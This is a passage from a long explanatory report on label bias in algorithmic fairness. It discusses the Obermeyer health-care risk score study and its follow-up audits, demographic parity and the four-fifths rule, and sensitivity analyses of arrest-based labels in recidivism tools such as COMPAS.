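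Total cost was a poor label for saving money as well as for identifying health need, as the column for avoidable costs shows. According to the evidence the researchers cite, care management reduces spending on hospital care by preventing crises, but spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A hospital that wanted savings would therefore want patients with high avoidable costs. The model trained on total cost found 18.7% of those costs, barely more than the 18.2% found by the model trained on chronic conditions and clearly less than the model trained on avoidable cost found.

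From this comparison Obermeyer and colleagues derive a test for bias from the choice of label. A developer trains one model on label Y and another on label Y′, which produce scores R and R′. The test asks whether the two models select the same proportion of Black patients when they select groups of similar size:

P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t)

Here t marks the same percentile of each score. The models for total cost and chronic conditions fail this test by 12.6 percentage points.

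Unlike equalized odds, the test does not treat either label as the truth. It can show that the choice between two plausible labels has large consequences for a group, but it can't show which label is better. Preferring chronic conditions still requires an argument that they are closer to what the programme is meant to address. Passing the test also wouldn't show that both labels are accurate, since they could share the same error.

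### What the manufacturer and the doctors corrected

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients in these data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The researchers and the product's manufacturer then tested a solution together. They kept the sample, the inputs and the training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. (A summary by Chicago Booth, one researcher's business school, gives 86%, which doesn't match these counts.) This was an experiment, and at publication the researchers still hoped to include such changes in a future version of the product.

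The software did not make the final decision for most patients, so doctors had a chance to correct its errors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. To see how much the doctors' decisions affected this share, the researchers simulated several other ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
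| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest by predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Sickest by predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

In the second and third rows, the number of people enrolled at each level of the score matches the hospital's, so these rows isolate the choice among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is well within what chance would produce (P = 0.83). The doctors' patients also had about half as many chronic conditions as those who would have been selected by predicted health from the same range of scores. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices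 that the data don't record, such as a patient's willingness to take part, but a hospital could not rely on their judgment to make up for the label.

### Later audits

The manufacturer's analysis remains the largest check on the finding. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) provide independent evidence from other data in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*. They found racial bias in the health indicators of a nationally representative American survey, and showed that care management models trained on the survey inherited it. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* reports that its authors have replicated the original study in other settings with other partners, but gives no figures.

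Most later work uses data from the original study. The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset with similar statistical properties. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost the same as the observed average of 1.36. But the predictions underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'.

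Modenesi and colleagues then sorted patients into clusters with similar medical histories and found two reasons for this gap. First, the score underestimated illness for everyone in a cluster of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. This cluster contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Second, within that cluster, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. A hospital could reduce the first problem by correcting the score for all patients with such histories, but the second would remain.

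They also trained two models that differed only in their label. Changing the label from cost to conditions reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving a gap of 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 relative to men's, and looking only at race would have missed this difference. The model trained on conditions showed no such difference. Because the data were synthetic, these results show how label bias works more clearly than how large it is among real patients.

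Another re-examination, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), tries to choose a label automatically. Its measure, AEquity, estimates how many records a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. When the researchers defined high-risk patients by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. When they used chronic conditions, there was no statistically significant difference, so the method selects chronic conditions as the label. This is the same answer Obermeyer and colleagues reached, but the method assumes that under a good label, high-risk patients look alike in both groups. If equally needy Black and White patients tend to have different illnesses, that assumption could lead to the wrong label.

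Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel suggest a partial remedy for developers who have no better label than cost in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023). Using the same released data, they trained simple and complex models to predict future cost and tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. They conclude that leaving out some inputs can make a model both more accurate about need and more equitable. This is probably because some inputs help predict cost by reflecting access to care, and a model without them is less able to learn how access affects cost. Developers must still have some measure of health need to know which inputs to drop.

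### Whether chronic conditions measure need

All these audits except Singh and Ramamurthy's use some measure of chronic conditions as the reference label, which is also a proxy for health need. The count comes largely from diagnoses in medical records, and patients must see a clinician to be diagnosed. Black patients in the original study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, although they were sicker. If doctors missed more of their conditions as a result, the true difference in health was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

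Medical records can miss many people whose blood tests suggest disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 186,449 members of UK Biobank, a British research project that tested every participant's blood on joining, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Among people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and doctors may reasonably decide not to record a borderline case, but many people had no record even after repeated abnormal results.

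The errors did not all disadvantage the same group. Among people with anaemia-range results, 57% of non-white participants already had a record, compared with 36% of white participants. But for diabetes, non-white participants without a record waited longer for one, after adjustment for age, deprivation and other factors. An auditor therefore can't assume that a count of diagnoses always understates illness in a disadvantaged group. Such errors could cancel out or accumulate when many conditions are added together.

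Jeong and colleagues also trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test for diabetes. With recorded diagnoses as the label, the model selected 32% of the non-white participants who had diabetes-range blood results but no recorded diagnosis. With the blood results as the label, it selected 89% of them, but it did so by selecting 74% of all non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, about 3% of whom had results in that range. The blood test may not be a neutral standard either, because HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

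That last point weakens one piece of evidence in the original study, because Black patients' higher HbA1c may overstate the difference in diabetes. It doesn't affect the results for blood pressure, kidney function or cholesterol. Measurement error could explain the whole finding only if several different measurements all exaggerated Black patients' illness, and the count of chronic conditions did so by about a quarter. Chronic conditions are an imperfect label, but there is strong evidence that they are better than cost for this purpose.

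Even a perfect measure of illness would not determine who should get a place in the programme. The programme is supposed to help the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, but someone with five stable conditions might gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with one condition that is out of control.

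Predicting the benefit directly also has problems. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lung cancer screening, in which one model ranks people by how many years of life they would gain from a scan. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy than White Americans, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. So even if a scan would catch the same tumour in a Black patient and a White patient, the model may predict fewer extra years for the Black patient and give them a lower priority.

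## Does demographic parity escape the problem?

An auditor can check demographic parity without a label, so it may appeal to people who distrust the label. If a hospital's cost records are biased, the auditor can ignore them and count who got a place. The two-world argument shows that this count can't reveal whether the records are wrong. Parity might still protect people from a faulty label if a fair system would select every group at the same rate.

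### Two beliefs about groups and records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian described two opposing worldviews, or sets of assumptions about groups and data. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the records accurately reflect the construct, so a gap between groups in the records is a real gap. "We're all equal" assumes that the groups are alike in the construct, so a gap in the records must come from how people produced them.

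Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, matched each worldview with a fairness criterion. They began by defining disparity amplification, in which the gap between groups in a system's decisions is larger than the gap in the construct. With Y* for the construct, a yes-or-no system amplifies disparity when

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)| > |P(Y* = 1 | G = 1) − P(Y* = 1 | G = 2)|

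In the invented health programme, the system selects 50% of group A and 25% of group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. In world one, half of each group is needy, so there is no gap in need and the system amplifies disparity. In world two, the gap in need is also 25 points, so the system does not amplify disparity.

A system that satisfies demographic parity never amplifies disparity, because the left side of the formula is zero. If the groups really are equal, parity is also the only way to avoid amplification, and a perfectly accurate system would satisfy it. Equalized odds guarantees that a system won't amplify disparity only if the records are accurate. If they aren't, a system can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparity, as the system in world one does.

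Calibration offers less protection, even with accurate records. Suppose half of each group will repay a loan. A score could give everyone in group 1 a 0.50 chance of repaying, about 98% of group 2 a 0.51 chance, and the rest of group 2 no chance. If nobody in that last category will repay, the score is calibrated for both groups. But a lender with a cutoff between 0.50 and 0.51 would lend to almost everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1. An auditor who compared selection rates would notice this disparity.

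These results are a good argument for parity in world one, but in world two parity limits accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if the gap in the construct is d, a system that satisfies parity can be right about at most 1 − d/2 of people, averaged over the two groups. With a gap of 25 points, the limit is 87.5%. The programme would have to give places to 250 people in group B who don't need them, turn away 250 people in group A who do, or combine the two.

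Someone could also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy without believing it's true. A college might decide to admit rich and poor applicants at the same rate because it doesn't want to hold their schools against them. Parity is then the goal itself, and it doesn't matter whether grades are accurate. The same policy is harder to defend for a health programme, which is supposed to treat the illnesses people have now, whatever caused them.

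Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to hold exactly in practice. They propose intermediate worldviews with a parameter for how biased the data are against a group. Someone would have to estimate that parameter from information outside the data.

### Training on mislabelled data

Developers can also impose parity as a constraint when they build a system. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, asked whether such constraints still work when the training labels are wrong. In their model, a firm accepts or rejects people using a single score, with a separate cutoff for each group. People with higher scores are more likely to be qualified, and the firm gains from accepting qualified people and loses from accepting others. An earlier decision maker recognized qualified members of the disadvantaged group only with probability β. At every score x, their recorded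 chance of being qualified is therefore too low by the same factor:

recorded chance at x = β × true chance at x

The firm chooses its cutoffs using these faulty records. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that the resulting decisions still satisfy demographic parity. The share of a group above a cutoff depends only on the group's scores, which a wrong label doesn't change. The decisions also still satisfy equal opportunity, measured against people's true qualifications. The error affects qualified people at the same rate whatever their score, so those still recorded as qualified have typical scores for qualified people. False positive rates are no longer equal, because the records list some qualified people as unqualified.

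If the earlier decision maker instead mistook unqualified members of the advantaged group for qualified ones, parity still holds, but equal opportunity generally fails. Parity is the only one of the three constraints that holds under both errors.

In an experiment with American credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the recorded repayment chances of Black borrowers. Without a fairness constraint, the rule that looked most profitable excluded Black borrowers completely, even at fairly low levels of bias. Every constraint they tested prevented this complete exclusion.

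Demographic parity keeps the selection rates equal, but the cutoffs still rise for both groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same spread of scores, so equal selection rates require the same cutoff. The lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. Among people with a certain score, 60% repay in group A and 50% in group B. The average is 55%, so the lender accepts them. If the records wrongly put group B's repayment rate at 35%, the average falls to 47.5% and the lender rejects everyone with this score, including creditworthy people in both groups.

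The result also depends on accurate scores. If the training data understate the disadvantaged group's scores, cutoffs that equalize selection rates in those data will generally not equalize them for people whose scores are correct. In healthcare, the inputs and the label may share the same error. Both come from insurance claims, so both may make a patient who can't get to a doctor look healthier than they are.

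### The hospital's selection rates

The care management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a good test for parity because they had evidence of need as well as cost. The selection rates below are this report's approximations, based on the study's counts. The sample had 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients, where a patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year. A cutoff at the 97th percentile selects about 3,000 of these. If 17.7% of those selected belong to Black patients, the selection rate for Black patients is about 531 out of 11,929, or 4.5%. The last two rows assume that the test data had the same racial mix as the full sample. The ratios use unrounded rates.

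| Selection of the top 3% | Black share | Black patients selected | White patients selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial score | 17.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.63 |
| Simulation with equal health at the cutoff | 46.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% | 0.16 |
| Researchers' model of total cost | 14.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.83 |
| Researchers' model of chronic conditions | 26.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 0.37 |

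The commercial score seems to favour Black patients when judged by demographic parity, although they had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. By the same measure, the simulated correction looks far less equal than the original score. A hospital that enforced parity would reduce the number of Black patient-years selected from about 531 to about 358, whereas the correction would increase it.

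No software could match the simulation, but the two models in the last rows are realistic alternatives. Parity favours the cost model, even though the other model finds more illness and the programme is meant to serve the sickest patients. The cost model would pass a four-fifths test, while the other would fail it badly.

Neither worldview fits this hospital. Costs understated Black patients' needs, so the developers' data did not accurately reflect those needs. But the groups were not equally healthy either. About 22% of Black patients had uncomplicated diabetes, compared with 8% of White patients, and 7% had kidney failure, compared with 3%. Demographic parity cannot account for these differences.

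A test for disparity amplification would also have missed the problem. If the simulated selection is a rough guide to who needed a place, the gap in need was almost 10 points, but the commercial score produced a gap of less than 2. Yeom and Tschantz's definition covers only gaps that are larger than justified, and the faulty label made this gap too small.

### Who gets a place, and a place in what

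Equal selection rates also don't determine which members of each group the system selects. Yeom and Tschantz give an extreme example in which half of each group deserves a positive decision. The system decides correctly for everyone in one group and wrongly for everyone in the other. It still selects half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity.

Less extreme versions can easily occur when developers use parity to compensate for a bad label. In world one of the health programme, parity requires 250 more places for group B. Suppose nothing in the records helps staff identify the needy people who were left off the list, so they choose at random from the 750 people not listed as needy. About 83 of the 250 new places would go to needy people. The programme would then reach about 333 of the 500 needy people in group B, compared with all 500 in group A, even though the selection rates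 would be equal.

If the staff use a score instead, the label affects the decision again. A hospital could offer places to the same percentage of patients in each group, choosing those with the highest scores, but a score trained on cost would still rank Black patients by their expected costs. Those who get little care because they lack transport would remain near the bottom of their group's list.

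Before calculating any rates, an auditor also has to accept a list of possible outcomes and decide which of them count as selection. At the hospital, an auditor could count only the patients identified automatically, or also those referred to their doctors, and might get different answers. If some patients mainly need a ride to the clinic and the hospital doesn't offer one, equal access to nurses won't reveal that. It also won't reveal that some people don't fit any of the categories.

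### How a screening rule became a metric

The best-known test of selection rates is the four-fifths rule in American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring practices that apply the same criteria to everyone but exclude one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group.

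*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to guidance issued in California in 1972. By one account, its drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that enforcement staff couldn't carry one out, and 80% was a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted the rule in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to set priorities. The agencies called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition".

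In 2015, computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a definition of disparate impact. Under the definition by Feldman and colleagues, a dataset has disparate impact if the minority's rate of positive outcomes is at most 80% of the majority's. Watkins and Chen point out that this treats evidence of disparate impact as proof of it, applies an employment rule to any decision, and compares the minority with the majority rather than with the group selected at the highest rate.

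That last change reverses the result for the hospital. Under the original wording, the ratio is 0.63 and White patients seem to be at a disadvantage. With the White majority as the denominator, the ratio is 1.59 and there is no disparate impact under the definition. Watkins and Chen also note that the ratio changes if an auditor compares rejections instead of selections. The hospital did not select about 95.5% of Black patients and 97.2% of White patients, which gives a ratio of 0.98.

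In court, a low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. The parties first argue about which population to use for comparison. For women firefighters in Brooklyn, it could be the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Judges also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. If the court finds a disparity, the employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

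A program that calculates a ratio and compares it with 0.8 leaves out all of this. The employer's defence is the omission that matters most for labels, because an employer who hires by predicted supervisor ratings would have to show that the procedure is related to the job, and it would be hard to do that without discussing what the ratings measure.

Watkins and Chen counted at least 600,000 downloads of fairness toolkits by February 2022, and most of the toolkits they examined suggested the 80% threshold. Aequitas also applied it to false positive rates, which the original rule does not cover. Fairlearn suggests no threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who noticed the omission, looked up the threshold in IBM's toolkit and used 80%.

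The rule is losing official support. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on legal questions, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to finish withdrawing its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

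After the withdrawal, employers could still be held liable for disparate impact under the statute, and could still argue business necessity. But they would lose the EEOC's official guidance on how to show that a selection procedure is related to the job. The 0.8 threshold could easily outlast that guidance because it is built into software.

### Parity as an alarm

A defender of parity can accept these limits and still find it useful as a warning. Yeom and Tschantz take this view of fairness tests in general, writing that a failed test should start an investigation. They suggest looking for causes such as a mismatch between the construct and the recorded data. They deliberately offer no algorithm for removing disparity, because that would treat the symptom. Removing it could also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had unlawfully discriminated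 by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap.

This is a reasonable use of parity, and it needs no label. In the invented hiring audit, a ratio of 0.70 is a good reason to ask how supervisors rate people. At the hospital, a ratio of 0.63 could have led an investigator to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score and discover the problem. But the investigator would have had to avoid assuming which group was disadvantaged, because the ratio alone suggested it was White patients.

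A demographic parity check can also miss a faulty label. With a threshold of 0.8, it would not have flagged the researchers' cost model, although that model's label had the same fault as the commercial software's.

An auditor who compares the gap in selection with the average gap in need can still miss a harmful label, because the programme is for the sickest 3% of patients and the groups differ much more at that extreme than they do on average. Black patients at the hospital had on average 1.58 times as many active chronic conditions as White patients, and the commercial score selected them at 1.59 times the rate of White patients, so the score looks almost perfect by this comparison. To correct it, the auditor would have to find out how many patients in each group are among the sickest, and anyone with that information could test the label directly.

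## How far a faulty label can distort measured error rates

Most auditors don't know the true outcomes, but they may have some idea of how the labels are wrong. That can be enough to calculate how far the measured error rates might be from the true ones. The gap depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the system's predictions follow the same pattern as the labeling errors.

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody observes every crime, so developers train and test the scores on rearrest. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, point out that rearrest depends on policing as well as on what people do. They cite limited evidence that policing is not a major cause of racial differences in arrests for violent crime. For drug crime, however, surveys find that White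 Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

### The distortion formula

Let Y* = 1 if a person reoffends, Y = 1 if the police rearrest them, and Ŷ = 1 if the system rates them as high risk. An auditor measures the true positive rate among people who were rearrested. Some of them reoffended and some may not have, so the measured rate is an average over both:

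P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G) = P(Y* = 1 | Y = 1, G) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, Y = 1, G) + P(Y* = 0 | Y = 1, G) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 0, Y = 1, G)

Now assume that the prediction and the label are independent given the construct and the group. Among reoffenders in the same group, for example, the system is then just as likely to give a high rating to those the police caught as to those they missed. The condition Y = 1 can therefore be dropped from the two terms that contain Ŷ. With q for the share of rearrested people who really reoffended, the formula becomes:

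measured TPR = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

TPR and FPR are the true positive and false positive rates for actual reoffending. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove this formula for several models of biased data.

Suppose everyone rearrested in group A reoffended, but a quarter of those rearrested in group B did not.

| | Group A | Group B |
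|---|---|---|
| Rearrested people who reoffended (q) | 100% | 75% |
| True positive rate for reoffending | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate for reoffending | No effect on the result | 50% |
| Measured true positive rate | 1 × 0.8 = 80% | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% |

The system appears to satisfy equal opportunity exactly, but the real gap is 10 points. It also gives a high rating to half the people in group B who did not reoffend. Some of them were wrongly arrested, and the audit counts their high ratings as correct.

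A faulty label can also make a fair system look unfair. If a system's true positive rate for actual reoffending is 80% and its false positive rate is 20% in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds. With the same values of q, its measured true positive rate is 80% in group A and 65% in group B. For any such system, the false gap is the difference in q between the groups times the difference between the system's true and false positive rates. Here that is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percentage points.

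### When the measured rates are right

Under the independence assumption, the measured true positive rate is correct in both groups if q is 1 in both, meaning that the police never arrest an innocent person. They may still miss many guilty people, and miss more of them in one group than in the other. Equal opportunity still holds under this kind of label bias, as it did in Liao and Naghizadeh's model.

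Equalized odds does not, because people who reoffended without being caught count as negatives. With s for the share of people not rearrested who really did not reoffend:

measured FPR = s × FPR + (1 − s) × TPR

If the true rates are again 80% and 20% in both groups, and s is 100% in group A and 75% in group B, the measured false positive rate is 20% in group A and 35% in group B.

Arrest labels can distort measures of equal opportunity even when policing is equally accurate in both groups. Suppose the police arrest every reoffender and wrongly arrest 5% of everyone else in each group. If half of group A and a tenth of group B reoffend, then q, the share of arrested people who reoffended, is 95% in group A and 69% in group B, because group B has a larger share of innocent people who could be wrongly arrested. For the same system, the measured true positive rates would be 77% in group A and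 61% in group B.

### When the system and the label share a pattern

The independence assumption fails if something other than reoffending affects both the prediction and the label. Suppose 100 people in a group reoffend, half of them in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Police catch 40 of the 50 reoffenders there and 10 of the 50 elsewhere. The system gives a high rating to 90% of reoffenders in the heavily policed neighbourhoods and 30% of those elsewhere, so it identifies 45 + 15 = 60 of the 100. But among the 50 who were caught, it identifies 36 + 3 = 39, so the measured rate is 78%. Every arrest was correct, so q is 1, and the measured rate is too high only because arrests and high ratings are both more common among reoffenders in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

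A developer can easily create such a system by adding more data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* gives the example of two people with equally long arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they are also less likely to reoffend. Yet they are more likely to be rearrested, because the heavier policing continues. A model that uses the neighbourhood therefore predicts arrests better but crimes worse.

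The paper proves that adding an input Z to a model that already uses inputs X makes its predictions of the construct worse on average if two conditions hold. The first is that, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with the label and the construct in opposite directions. The second is that the fuller model's prediction is linear in Z. Developers can calculate the correlation with the label from their data, but they usually have to make an assumption about the correlation with the construct.

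To see how much depends on that assumption, the researchers used 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another on those plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had no record of actual offending, so they simulated it in many ways. The simpler model was better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the fuller model was better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. In the hospital data discussed earlier, which included a measure of health need, leaving out past costs and demographics helped the model find more high-need patients at every programme size.

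The usual advice to use all available data is still sound if the label differs from what it is meant to measure only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. Arrest, as a label for offending, is unlikely to meet that condition where policing varies by neighbourhood.

### How many hidden offences would overturn a finding

Fogliato and colleagues avoid assuming any pattern in the errors. They use sensitivity analysis to ask how many wrong labels it would take to change the result of an audit. Their main measure, α, is the share of White defendants who reoffended without being rearrested. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the labels of Black defendants are accurate, though they call these assumptions implausible in practice. The second assumption is easier to accept if α is read as the extra hidden offending among White defendants compared with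 Black defendants, and a supplement to the paper shows how to drop it.

They first applied the method to COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that the score had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for White defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with positive labels whom the system rates as low risk, or 1 minus the true positive rate. For White defendants, the false positive rate was 23% and the false negative rate was 48%.

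To see how undetected offences could change these figures, suppose that 400 of 1,000 White defendants were rearrested and another 100 reoffended without being caught. These counts are invented, but the starting error rates are real.

| Ratings of the 100 hidden reoffenders | True false negative rate | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All high risk | 38.4% | 7.6% |
| 52 high risk, like those rearrested | 48.0% | 17.2% |
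| All low risk | 58.4% | 27.6% |

The middle row satisfies the independence assumption, so the false negative rate doesn't change. The other rows show its lowest and highest possible values. In general, if p is the share of all White defendants who were rearrested, and m is the share of all White defendants who were both rated low and rearrested, the true false negative rate lies between m/(p + α) and (m + α)/(p + α).

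White defendants have a higher measured false negative rate than Black defendants and a lower measured false positive rate. Counting White defendants' hidden reoffending would narrow the first gap only if the system gave a high rating to more than 52% of the hidden reoffenders. The system would then be better at identifying reoffenders the police missed than those they caught, which Fogliato and colleagues consider unlikely. The second gap would narrow only if the system gave a high rating to fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders. Both conditions can't be true, so hidden reoffending among White defendants can't make both gaps smaller.

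A finding by Fogliato and colleagues weakens one defence of COMPAS, which is that its unequal error rates follow from unequal rearrest rates, as the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues might suggest. On that view, the gaps might disappear if both groups reoffended equally often. Reoffending rates would be equal if α were 0.12, but at that value, most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders between high and low ratings make the gaps larger than the measured ones.

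COMPAS's calibration across races, which the defenders also cited, is sensitive to small errors in the label. Using a standard regression test, Fogliato and colleagues found that calibration could fail at α = 0.04 if the hidden reoffenders had certain scores, and that it might fail at 0.07 whatever their scores were. In a second test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make calibration fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. The number rose to 30 when the researchers assumed that no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any one score were hidden.

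Label errors could also explain an apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006 and tested it on held-out records of 55,031 people. The score overestimated the risk of rearrest for White people. But if 1,001 White people had reoffended without being caught, in addition to the 13,552 who were caught, the score could have been calibrated for reoffending. Those 1,001 people would be 6.9% of all White reoffenders. If many more had gone uncaught, the score could be underestimating White people's risk of reoffending.

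These results show that some conclusions are fragile, though they may still be right. The small numbers, such as 20 people at one score, are worst cases, and Fogliato and colleagues expect hidden reoffenders to be spread across the scores. The finding about α = 0.07 is stronger because it doesn't depend on which scores the hidden reoffenders have.

Narrowing the possibilities further requires assumptions that may be hard to defend. In their supplement, Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate from the COMPAS data what share of reoffenders escaped arrest. Using the same type of model, they estimated 13% for White defendants when they assumed that some people are certain to reoffend, and 55% when they assumed that everyone is certain either to reoffend or not to. They attribute such results to false assumptions and poor models.

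A calibration test on a proxy is informative without an estimate of α in one situation, when the proxy depends on group only through the construct. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* considers such proxies. If race affected arrest only through offending, a score that was calibrated for offending would also be calibrated for arrest, so a failed test on arrests would reveal a real problem. Passing the test would mean less, because a noisy proxy can hide a problem. Where policing differs by race, a failed test no longer shows that the score is miscalibrated for offending. A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows how misleading a pass can be. As the researchers made the label more biased, the predictions stayed calibrated for it but became less and less calibrated for the true label.

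### Causal sensitivity analysis

Fogliato and colleagues had to derive new formulas for each measure and set of assumptions. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) find the bounds by computer. The analyst draws a causal graph with arrows from causes to effects, such as from reoffending to rearrest. The analyst then sets a limit δ on the share of wrong labels, P(Y ≠ Y*), and adds any other assumptions, such as no false arrests. The software searches for the lowest and highest values of the fairness metric consistent with the data and the assumptions.

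The search is feasible because every variable in the analysis has only a few possible values. Each variable can then respond to the others in only finitely many ways, so a causal model can be written as a list of probabilities, one for each pattern of responses. The fairness metric becomes a ratio of polynomials in these probabilities. If the software stops before finding the exact bounds, the range it gives is still valid but may be too wide.

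Fawkes and colleagues reproduced the COMPAS bounds in this way and then changed the assumptions. When they removed the arrow from a defendant's other characteristics to the proxy, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value. Without that arrow, the label and the prediction are independent given reoffending and race, and the analysis already ruled out false arrests, so the measured rate is correct under the distortion formula. An analyst could easily mistake this certainty for a finding about COMPAS, but it comes from assuming that neighbourhood, age and all other characteristics have no direct effect on arrest. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few as possible.

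They also tested three types of model on 14 common fairness datasets and found that even small biases could make a fairness result uninformative. Equalized odds was more fragile than either error rate alone because their measure uses the larger of the two gaps. Comparisons of the share of positive predictions that were correct were even more fragile, while demographic parity was the most robust. In a widely used income dataset, if up to 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing, a model trained to satisfy equalized odds could have the largest possible violation.

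Errors in 5% of labels can change a true positive rate a lot because the rate describes only people with positive outcomes, who may be a small part of the population. Suppose a system identifies 80 of the 100 people with positive labels in a population of 1,000. If up to 50 labels, or 5%, could be wrong, the system might have missed 50 more positive people, and its true positive rate would be 53%. Or the 20 people with positive labels whom it did not identify might be negative, and the rate would be 100%. Bounds this wide are useful as a warning, but an auditor needs evidence about the errors to reach a conclusion.

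### Combining several imperfect labels

Such evidence can come from other proxies for the same construct. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, treat health as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly but that affects several measurements. They used the data released with the hospital study and combined eight proxies, including medical cost, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure and HbA1c. In simplified form, their model for each proxy is:

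Yⱼ = λⱼ × Y* + δⱼ × race + noise

Here λⱼ is how strongly proxy j reflects health, and δⱼ is how much the proxy differs between Black and White patients who are equally healthy. Researchers who study psychological tests call a difference like δⱼ differential item functioning. It occurs, for instance, when two equally able students have different chances of answering a question correctly because of their backgrounds.

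The researchers estimated that medical costs were 21.9% higher for White patients than for equally healthy Black patients (95% confidence interval: 18.7% to 25.2%). When they used predicted cost to identify who needs care, adjusting the prediction for race only slightly reduced the difference in health between Black and White patients with the same score. Predicting latent health instead largely removed that difference.

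The model must assume that the relationships are linear, that the noise follows a normal distribution, and that the proxies are related to each other only through health. The last assumption is doubtful here because one of the eight proxies, total cost, includes another, avoidable cost. Cost and recorded conditions also both depend on access to doctors, so the model may overestimate the health of patients who lack access.

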